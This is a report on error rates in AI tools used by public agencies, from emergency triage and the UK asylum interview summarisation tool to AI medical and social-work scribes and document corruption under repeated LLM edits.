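When urgent cases are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 tips, of which 1 per cent are urgent, and its model correctly sorts 95 per cent of the urgent tips and 97 per cent of the others. The model would flag 950 urgent tips and 2,970 that are not urgent. These figures are invented because ICE has not published an error rate for its system.

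| | Labelled urgent | Labelled not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent tips | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other tips | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,920 | 96,080 | 100,000 |

The model classifies about 97 per cent of all tips correctly, but only 950 of the 3,920 tips it labels urgent, or about 24 per cent, are urgent. Because there are 99 non-urgent tips for every urgent one, even a small error rate among the non-urgent tips produces more false alarms than there are correctly labelled urgent tips.

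At 30 minutes each, analysts would need 1,960 hours to read every tip labelled urgent. If analysts eventually read all the tips, the false alarms add no work overall, but they make the queue for the 950 urgent tips four times as long as necessary. The 50 missed urgent tips are much harder to find because they make up only about one in 1,900 of the tips labelled not urgent, and reading all of those would take 48,000 hours.

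If half the tips were urgent, about 97 per cent of the same model's urgent labels would be correct. Test results can therefore mislead, because researchers often include far more emergencies than a service would see. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an accuracy of 89 per cent on 50 written cases, but 25 of those needed immediate emergency care. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50 per cent on that test, and close to zero in a clinic where emergencies are rare.

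A real system that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest has produced similar numbers, though it uses machine learning other than a large language model. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a research review, cites an evaluation of the system after it went live. The system detected 84.5 per cent of cardiac arrests and gave no alert on 97.1 per cent of other calls, yet only 17.1 per cent of its alerts were for actual cardiac arrests. Those rates imply that about seven calls in 1,000 involved a cardiac arrest. Missed cases often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. The system may therefore miss cardiac arrests disproportionately often when callers struggle with the language.

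### Setting the threshold when costs are unequal

Many classifiers give each case a probability, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system flags it. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a tip is urgent, *M* the cost of missing an urgent tip and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the tip unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is the better choice when

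*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should flag a tip when the chance that it is urgent is at least 50 per cent. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 1 per cent, and the system should flag a tip even when it is very probably not urgent.

In the example above, suppose a lower threshold lets the model catch 99 per cent of urgent tips but sort only 90 per cent of the others correctly. The misses fall from 50 to 10, the false alarms rise from 2,970 to 9,900, and only 9 per cent of urgent labels are right. That is 6,930 more false alarms for 40 more urgent tips, or about 173 for each one. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing an urgent tip is more than 173 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes half an hour of an analyst's time and a miss could lead to a death, many people would accept that.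 With a small staff, though, the longer queue could delay the urgent tips that the model would have caught at the higher threshold.

The calculation needs probabilities that match reality, and a language model that writes only "urgent" or "not urgent" provides none. Asking the model to rate its confidence may not help. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6 per cent of the models' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that they rated as less urgent. Any threshold on those ratings that caught one of the 23 would also have flagged almost everything else.

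A developer can also change the balance through the prompt. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests models that advise patients, reports results with and without extra instructions. For Mistral Large 3, the instructions cut the share of cases rated too low from 32.6 to 9.6 per cent, while the share rated too high rose only from 25.9 to 27.4 per cent. The trade-off was smaller than in the tip example because the prompt improved the model's judgement as well as making it more cautious. In 66 of 261 wrong answers from the model, the response rated the case too low and appeared to break off at the test's length limit, so a longer limit might have corrected them.

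*TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency calls from speakers with Caribbean accents, orders the queue to avoid missing emergencies, at the risk of moving less urgent calls ahead. If the speech recognition software has low confidence in its transcript and the caller sounds distressed, the call goes to the front for a person to hear, even if the transcript contains nothing alarming. The system sets only the order of calls, and trained dispatchers still assign the medical priority.

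### Evidence from emergency triage

Emergency services have to sort people by urgency before they know exactly what is wrong, a process called triage. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. The EU classes AI systems that set priorities for emergency calls as high-risk. Researchers have tested language models on triage more than on most other kinds of routing.

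#### How often people get it wrong

Human triage is the baseline, and it includes many errors. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million US emergency department visits in which staff under-triaged 3.3 per cent of patients and over-triaged about 29 per cent. This suggests that staff accept many false alarms to avoid misses.

Human error rates also depend on how researchers define an error. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* examined a protocol that emergency operators use to send ambulances. It found over-triage above 90 per cent for falls and back pain, and under-triage above 10 per cent for heart problems and overdoses. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, objected that the study had treated three priority levels as "urgent". They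 also argued that a patient who turns out to be stable may still have been at risk when the call came in. Their organisation maintains the protocol, but the objection is reasonable, because an operator has to decide before anyone has examined the patient.

Tests of language models in triage usually treat a nurse's or doctor's rating as the correct answer, but *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) warns that nurses' ratings vary and are not a perfect standard.

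#### How often models get it wrong

Results for language models vary too much for a single average to be useful. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* lists earlier studies in which agreement with human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the Greek hospital data, Nedos and colleagues found agreement between 0.176 and 0.467, on a version of the scale that penalises large differences more. The models gave the same urgency level as the doctors for 34 to 59 per cent of patients.

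All seven models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors did. But the researchers also asked the models which patients needed admission to hospital, and GPT-5 in Instant mode identified fewer than a quarter of those the doctors admitted. A model can therefore err on the side of safety in one routing decision and make dangerous errors in another, even with the same patients and the same prompt. These were general models in their default settings, and all have since been superseded.

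Some studies found very little severe under-triage. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), the four leading language model set-ups never rated an emergency two or more levels too low, while older classifiers did so for 27 to 31 per cent of emergencies. But the test included only 26 emergencies, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of around 10 per cent.

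*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of AI triage tools in general, found under-triage rates from 2 to 17.2 per cent. The lowest rate came from a study that may have counted only errors likely to cause harm. None of the reviewed studies reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage.

Higher accuracy can also come with more misses. Lee and colleagues describe a machine learning model that sorted emergency cases more accurately than call-centre specialists, at 60.8 per cent against 47.6 per cent. The gain came mainly from less over-triage, which fell from 45.7 to 31.1 per cent, while under-triage rose from 6.7 to 8.1 per cent. Whether the model is an improvement depends on how much worse under-triage is than over-triage.

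One way to reduce over-triage is to make the model follow a clinical guideline. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested language models on notes from telephone triage. When asked directly for a decision, the models over-triaged up to 44 per cent of cases, and up to 50 per cent in one subset. The researchers then built a system in which the model selects one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and answers its questions, and the guideline determines the result. On the same subset, this cut over-triage to at most 2 per cent and kept under-triage low. However, the researchers work for a software company and tested their own system, and the model still has to make a routing decision when it chooses the guideline.

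#### Police calls

A model may also respond to details that should not affect priority. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency calls, changing one detail, such as whether a man who left a backpack at a subway station wore Islamic dress. Eleven models assigned each call one of five fixed priority levels, in English and Mandarin.

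The detail changed the priority mainly when the call left the severity unclear, and the effect largely disappeared when the call described an obvious emergency, such as an attack in progress. References to religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by gender and race. The changes didn't always follow stereotypes, and gender mattered more in Mandarin while race mattered more in English. Fifteen invented calls cannot show how often this would happen in a real control room. But every answer the researchers counted was one of the five valid priority levels, so a check against the list of levels would not have flagged any of them.

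#### Use on live calls

US emergency call centres already use AI to triage non-emergency calls, according to a federal report cited by Guey and colleagues, and Seattle uses it to help triage medical emergencies. There is still little evidence about language models in this role. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency medical dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two used large language models, and both relied on written scenarios or simulated calls. In one, GPT-4o Mini chose the same highest-priority ambulance request as paramedics 76.5 per cent of the time, and 93.8 per cent when all the paramedics agreed, so it differed from them more often in cases where they also disagreed with each other.

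A randomised trial tested the older cardiac arrest detectors on real calls. The software detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers working without it detected 77.5 per cent. But dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Dispatchers who received alerts were also no faster, and about five in six of those alerts were false.

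## Errors in summaries and transcripts

In the invented case of the woman who left hospital, the summary was "Left hospital, living with sister, cannot pay rent". If her letter also says that her sister's landlord wants her out by the end of the month, the summary is still true, but an official who reads only the summary has no reason to open the letter and will not know that she is about to become homeless.

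A summary loses information, so nobody can reconstruct the original from it. Extraction loses information too, but its schema lists the expected fields, so an empty field shows that something may be missing. A summary usually has no such list. The developer can ask for "the key facts" in the prompt, but the model selects which facts to include as it generates the text word by word.

Omissions in a summary take longer to find than false statements. A reader can check a statement against the matching passage in the source, but has to read the whole source to find an omission, without knowing what to look for. This uses up the time the summary was supposed to save.

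### Four kinds of error

Suppose a man applying for asylum gives this answer in his interview: "Police came to my shop twice. The second time they beat my brother and asked where I was. My cousin told me they came back in March." A summary of this answer could be wrong in four ways.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Police came to his shop twice. | The beating and the search for him are missing |
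| Distortion | Police threatened his brother. | They beat the brother |
| Invention | Police detained him overnight. | He never mentioned being detained |
| Wrong attribution | He saw the police return in March. | His cousin told him about it |

Wrong attribution could do great harm to the claim, even though it may look like the least serious of the four. If the man left the country in February, then according to the summary he witnessed something that happened after he had gone, and a caseworker may conclude that he is lying.

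Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is an error only if the missing fact matters for the reader's task. *Digital Privacy*, by the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argues that summarising an asylum case "necessarily requires omission, simplification, and selection". Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* makes a similar point about AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the notes. It compares a scribe to a second clinician in the room, with their own assumptions, rather than to a stenographer.

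Those assumptions can affect some groups more than others. Lepone (2025) reported on a study of care-note summaries written by Gemma, a Google language model. The summaries mentioned health problems more often for men, presented women's problems as less severe and sometimes left out details of women's needs. A social worker cannot see this pattern by reading one woman's summary, because it appears only across many summaries.

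### The UK's asylum interview tool

In the UK, people who claim asylum explain in an interview why they fled, and the transcript can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool named Asylum Case Summarisation to produce a short summary of the transcript for the caseworker who decides the claim. The department says only that the tool uses a large language model. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), an account of a Wired magazine article, identifies it as the older GPT-4, and newer models have long since surpassed both.

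Some facts never reach the model because they are not in the transcript. The borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), found officials asking applicants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts. Most caseworkers who answered the inspector's survey thought two hours was too short for an interview. The department replied that it had allowed longer interviews since November 2024.

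#### The pilot

The Home Office tested the tool in two eight-week phases, in May and June 2024 and in September and October 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each phase. The caseworkers came from two offices that the department picked because they were available. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

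Specialists checked every summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent of the summaries for being inaccurate or lacking information. The department has not said how many of those had false statements and how many had omissions.

With the remaining summaries, caseworkers took 23 minutes (32 per cent) less than the comparison group to review a transcript. These figures imply about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and 49 with it. The caseworkers recorded their own times, and the evaluation does not report how long the specialists spent checking.

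In a survey after the first phase, 77 per cent of the 26 users who answered said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. Critics have often cited the finding that 23 per cent were not fully confident in the summaries, which represents only about six caseworkers. However, specialists had already approved the summaries that these six doubted.

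The summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result. References would make statements in the summary quicker to check, but they would not point users to facts the summary left out.

Reviewers then scored a sample of decisions from both groups and found a similar proportion acceptable. The department concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality". But the specialists had removed the bad summaries before the caseworkers made those decisions, so the comparison does not show how that 9 per cent would have affected them.

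The scores are also a crude measure. Tuckett calculated that, on the same scoring system, only 54 per cent of decisions in the main asylum offices were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, before the summary tool was in general use. When nearly half of all decisions already have significant faults, a small sample is unlikely to reveal a few more faulty decisions caused by bad summaries.

#### What happened after April 2026

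The rollout date moved, and official statements about it conflict. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* gave January 2026 as the target for full rollout, and Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month* later gave April.

On 20 April 2026, Norris, the minister then responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that the department had not yet rolled out the tool. Norris gave two more answers on 28 April, writing in one that the tool was still not operational and in the other that it had become operational "as of today 27/04". That date suggests that officials drafted one of these two answers before the launch and the other on the day of the launch.

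The tool has been in live use since then. Open Rights Group found that it was available to all asylum caseworkers from April, and the department's own specialists checked some of its live output between April and July.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22 per cent. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that reached this stage failed again. Counting only those 30 as failures, the rate is 15 per cent. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group calls both rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9 per cent.

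The department now defines failure differently, which complicates that comparison. Under the marking rule Illingworth quotes, specialists score each summary on five criteria, but it fails only if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, does not by itself fail a summary.

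A summary with no false statements could therefore pass even if it omitted the central fact of the claim, unless the specialist found it useless for orientation. The pilot's 9 per cent included summaries with missing information. The live figure may exclude many of these, but it may also include accurate summaries that a specialist found unhelpful. Nobody outside the department can tell which effect is larger.

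In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, but most summaries now go straight to caseworkers. Illingworth estimates that specialists check about three in 1,000, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. The department has not published the number of summaries, which may be far lower than the number of cases. Even if the tool produced only 10,000 summaries, specialists checked 2 per cent of them.

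Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15 per cent of 10,000 summaries were faulty, there would have been 1,500 to report. Caseworkers may have noticed many of these without reporting them, so the small number of reports is not evidence that the summaries are good.

The time saved in the pilot has not led to more decisions. EIN reports that the average number of decisions per month since April was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Staffing and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they do not show that the tool slows caseworkers down. Wired reported that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June.

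#### Can a summary influence a decision it does not make?

The department says the tool is an aid and cannot decide a claim. Norris wrote that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Wired that the department monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations. In the pilot, none of the caseworkers interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decision, and the reviewers did not link any flawed decision to the tool.

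Critics reply that a summary can affect a decision without making it. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* describes a legal opinion that three barristers wrote for Open Rights Group. They argue that the tool gives the caseworker new text, which may "filter out" crucial information. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Caseworkers have a duty to read all the evidence, but they can read both documents without comparing them.

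How caseworkers read a transcript after seeing the summary matters a great deal. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved came from the time for reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is slightly overstated, because some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who returns to a case after several weeks may find the right pages sooner without skipping anything important.

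A summary can mislead even a caseworker who reads every page of the transcript. Suppose a man talks for 40 pages about his debt to a militia and mentions once that he attended a banned church. If the summary covers only the debt, the caseworker may look for evidence about the debt and treat the church as background, although it could be his strongest ground for protection.

The man would probably spot the omission at once, but the department does not tell applicants that it has used AI on their claim and does not show them the summary. The barristers consider this likely to be unlawful.

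Outsiders have little evidence to settle the argument. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold further documents on the evaluation of its asylum pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Open Rights Group says the borders inspectorate has asked it for more information while choosing next year's topics. In a separate case in July, a judge accused the department of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. Wired did not say whether the department's approved tools were involved.

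### Transcription in social work

The asylum tool starts from an existing transcript, but many tools for social workers start from audio, which adds a step where errors can occur. Speech recognition software turns the conversation into text, and a language model may then write a case note from that text. If the software gets a word wrong, the model can write a fluent sentence based on the mistake, and nothing in the note will show that the recording was unclear.

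Transcription tools have spread quickly. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities in the UK used the same one in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works, studied the tools in 17 authorities by talking to social workers and to the people who buy and evaluate them. The tools it studied use foundation models, the large general-purpose models that also underlie chatbots.

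The social workers spend only about a fifth of their week in direct contact with the people they support, and paperwork takes up much of the rest. Most of them were enthusiastic, but they had also caught serious errors, from "gibberish" in place of names to false reports that someone had suicidal thoughts. The time they spent checking each document ranged from a few minutes to hours.

A false report of suicidal thoughts can do lasting damage because it goes into the file under the social worker's name, and a colleague or a court may later treat it as something a professional heard. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that some social workers had seen misrepresentations that "could directly lead to harm". *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from BASW, the social workers' professional association, repeats the study's warning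 of "professional or legal repercussions" for social workers.

The study gives no error rate, and interviews could not have produced a reliable one, since social workers can describe only the errors they noticed. Their accounts probably over-represent false statements relative to omissions. A social worker who reads that a client is suicidal will remember whether the client said so, but may not notice that the tool left out a remark. Parker also says the tools' output may be as good as, or better than, an overworked social worker's own notes.

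### Transcription in health care

Researchers have measured errors more systematically in medical notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, including recordings from UK primary care with real doctors and actors as patients. The scribes produced 565 notes. The researchers had no version numbers for the products, so the results apply to the software as it was in June and August 2026.

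The errors they found cover all four kinds.

| Error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The doctor asks about allergies and the patient answers | A prescription, but nothing about allergies |
| Distortion | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose |
| Invention | A phone call, so no physical examination | Findings from a physical examination |
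| Wrong attribution | The patient's grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |

In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. With a real patient, this error could have been dangerous, because a doctor who relied on the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In both cases, the scribe should have noted that the recording was unclear.

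The researchers found at least one confirmed error in 31 per cent of the notes. The rate was 21 per cent for one scribe product and 40 and 42 per cent for the other two. The first worked from written transcripts and the others from audio, so misheard words may explain part of the gap. None of the three had access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates in many real clinics. The overall rate falls to 25 per cent if invented names and dates are not counted.

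#### How the definition of an error changes the rate

To count the errors, Fox and colleagues had one language model search the notes for possible mistakes. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. The researchers counted only the possible mistakes that survived this check. Two clinicians looked at samples of the confirmed errors and agreed with 32 out of 33.

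They also looked at 13 possible mistakes that the models had rated as important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. The models had rejected some of these as too minor or as normal practice in doctors' notes. The strict count therefore leaves out some errors that a doctor would recognise.

The researchers then repeated part of the review with the same model, notes and settings, but told the reviewing model to be more lenient in confirming possible mistakes. The share it confirmed rose from 9 to 79 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error.

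The asylum figures of 9, 15 and 22 per cent also come from different rules for what counts as a failure, and changing the rule can change a rate by more than these figures differ. An agency that publishes an error rate for summaries needs to publish the marking instructions with it.

The definition also affects how common omissions seem. In earlier audits of AI medical notes, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors, with the highest figure coming from a test of ChatGPT-4 on consultation transcripts. Fox and colleagues put the share at only 23 per cent. They found omissions in 15 per cent of notes, close to the 18 per cent in a trial where doctors reviewed their own AI-drafted notes. The rates of notes lacking something important are therefore fairly similar in these two studies, and omissions' share of all errors varies largely because studies differ in how many other errors they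 count.

#### Comparison with notes by people

Doctors' own notes also have gaps. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic, compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair covering the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). In that clinic, the tool seems to have left out less than the clinicians did but got slightly more wrong.

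By contrast, AI notes scored worse than human notes on every measure in a larger comparison that Fox and colleagues cite. Thirty raters scored notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standardised cases, without knowing who had written them. The people in that test may have had more time to write than a clinician has between appointments. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, and when researchers had 220 emergency department notes rated twice on that scale, the two sets of scores barely correlated.

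*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six products in Canadian primary care, rated all their notes good to excellent but found persistent omissions. Side conversations, several speakers and complicated conditions affected the quality of the notes. A social worker on a home visit may face all of these at once, for example when children interrupt and two parents disagree about what happened.

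## How errors build up over steps and change over time

The letter from the woman who left hospital passes through six steps before the agency pays her, and each step can add an error. Suppose each step gets 1 per cent of records wrong, whatever happened at the steps before it. A record then has a 99 per cent chance of getting through one step without an error. Its chance of getting through all six is 0.99 multiplied by itself six times, or about 94.1 per cent, so about 5.9 per cent of records pick up at least one error. For *k* steps that each go wrong with independent probability *p*, the formula is

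chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An agency that handles 100,000 such letters a year would have about 5,900 faulty records, even though every step is 99 per cent accurate. The share of faulty records grows with the number of steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which applies the formula to automated business processes, puts the chance of a faultless result at 90.4 per cent for 10 steps and 36.6 per cent for 100.

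### Where the formula goes wrong

Errors at different steps tend to cluster, as they do across the fields of a form, because a badly scanned letter is likely to cause errors in extraction, routing and summary. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) discusses the same formula for outputs with many parts and calls it an "intuition pump" rather than a precise bound, because one early misunderstanding can spoil everything that depends on it.

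If every step really has a 1 per cent error rate, the share of faulty records must still lie between 1 and 6 per cent. It is 1 per cent if the same letters go wrong at every step, which puts six errors in each faulty record, and 6 per cent if no letter goes wrong twice. The formula's 5.9 per cent is therefore close to the worst case.

The formula can also overstate the danger because it counts errors that do not affect the final result. A clerk may correct a misread date, or no later step may use it.

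It understates the danger when the estimate of *p* is too low, which can easily happen if developers test each step separately on clean, short examples. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open reasoning models a task with many small steps, then a version with twice as many. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the opening steps of the longer version, even though both versions opened with the same steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt.

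Information can also get lost between steps. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had small open models solve maths problems in a chain of four calls. Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0 per cent of the problems when each call after the first received only the previous call's output, and 55.5 per cent when those calls also received the original problem. It solved 79.5 per cent in a single call.

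A model can follow a step's instructions exactly and still leave out something a later step needs, so this loss may not appear in any single step's error rate. The models in that test had at most 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less. But a newer model of the same size, Gemma 4 12B, still lost 37 points.

### How an error changes along the way

An error can become harder to recognise as later steps build on it, but the formula treats an error only as present or absent. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four language model steps to write reports on companies' finances. The models extracted figures from official filings, calculated changes and ratios, wrote a report, and reviewed it for consistency without seeing the filings.

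The researchers altered 346 figures right after extraction, for example shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40 per cent. They then asked GPT-4o, which also did not have the filings, to find suspicious claims at each stage. It caught 72.0 per cent of the altered figures in the extracted data but only 50.9 per cent in the final report.

In one example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The next model calculates an increase of 8.3 per cent from the wrong figure, and the one after that attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The report then contains a false amount, a false percentage and a false explanation, all consistent with each other, and the reviewing model approves it.

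In a second experiment, 60.7 per cent of the planted errors remained at the end when there were no checks. When a program compared the figures with reference values after every step, 16.2 per cent remained. With a single comparison at the end, 58.4 per cent remained, partly because there was no later step to correct the errors it reported. Many agencies would not have reference values to compare with.

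An early mistake also affects more of the later work. In the chains tested in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), one model wrote a plan for the others to follow, and most of the failures that later models could not repair began with a flawed plan.

A changed value can do more damage than a missing one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that a Llama model classified 80 per cent of English claims correctly with intact evidence. Its accuracy fell to 56 per cent when the researchers removed key evidence, and to 22 per cent when they edited the evidence to mislead. Accidental errors are probably less harmful than edits designed to deceive, but a model or a caseworker can at least detect that evidence is missing, whereas an altered fact looks like any other.

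### DELEGATE-52

In the chains above, each step produces something new. Staff may also have a model edit the same document many times, for example to update a care plan or reorganise a case file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), from Microsoft Research, measured how much of a document stays intact after repeated edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, each with a typical kind of document, such as accounting ledgers, recipes, film subtitles and Python code.

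#### The test

Grading a long series of edits would normally require a correct version of the document after every edit. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with one that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no errors, the merged ledger will match the original.

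Each such pair of interactions is a round trip, so ten round trips make 20 interactions. After each round trip, a program written for that type of document compares the result with the original and gives a score out of 100. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

The researchers tested 19 models in 310 set-ups, using real, fairly short documents of at most 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), or a few thousand words. The models also received a larger set of related files that they did not need for the task, as often happens in an office.

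#### Results

The last column of the table shows the score each model would have reached if it had lost the same share of content in every round trip as in the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 6 | After 20 | Constant-rate prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 91.4 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 86.8 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
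| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 70.9 | 49.5 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 71.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

By the end, the three best models had lost an average of about 25 per cent of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50 per cent. Python files stayed almost intact, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better on repetitive documents full of numbers than on ordinary prose, which is a problem for agencies that work with letters and notes.

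Most of the loss came in sudden drops. Round trips in which a document lost 10 points or more accounted for at least 80 per cent of each model's total loss, and 55 per cent of GPT-5.4's runs included at least one such round trip. Between these drops, a document could come through a round trip almost intact, so someone who checked a single edit might well have found nothing wrong.

The type of damage also differed between models. Missing content accounted for over 70 per cent of the loss for weak models such as GPT-4o, but about a quarter for the two Claude 4.6 models, which mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. A reader may notice that a document has become shorter, but has to compare it with the original to find an altered amount.

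Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the unneeded files raised its final score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 77.8.

The researchers also gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which in principle let a model change one line and leave the rest alone. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average. They had more text to process, and they still often wrote out whole files instead of running code. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points and used code more than the others, so the disadvantage may shrink or disappear in better models.

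#### Does a constant error rate fit?

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8 per cent of the content in its first round trip. If it had kept the same share every time, its score after ten round trips would have been 0.968 to the power of ten, or about 72 out of 100. The measured score was 80.9, and the other 18 models also scored higher than this method predicted. For Gemini, the prediction was less than two points out for the first 12 interactions, but the model lost only three more points over the last eight.

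Repetition probably explains some of this slowdown. Each document had only 5 to 10 different edits, so most runs had to reuse some. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 repeat one edit and its reversal ten times, its final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 for varied edits. An agency whose staff make many kinds of changes to a file may therefore see less of a slowdown than these figures suggest.

A mix of robust and fragile documents would have a similar effect. Suppose half the documents never lose anything, and the other half lose 10 per cent of what remains in every round trip. After one round trip, an average of 95 per cent remains. At a constant rate, that would fall to 60 per cent after ten round trips, but the actual average would be 67 per cent because the fragile documents lose a smaller amount each time. The average rate of loss falls even though each document's rate stays constant.

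Researchers have disagreed over the same question for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which every model's failure rate seemed to fall as tasks went on. This convinced Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But Zhao proved that a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same kind of curve, so the curve cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a given task.

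An agency should therefore be careful when interpreting a falling average loss per step, which may mean that later steps are safer or only that the fragile files were already damaged. GPT-5.4 was still losing content when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, and its score ended below 60.

#### How far the results apply

A record in a data path rarely goes through 20 rewrites. After six interactions, the three best models had lost between 9 and 15 per cent. The test is closer to a file that staff repeatedly ask a model to revise. Even the six-interaction figures do not forecast losses in a six-step data path, because extraction copies a few values out of a document rather than rewriting all of it.

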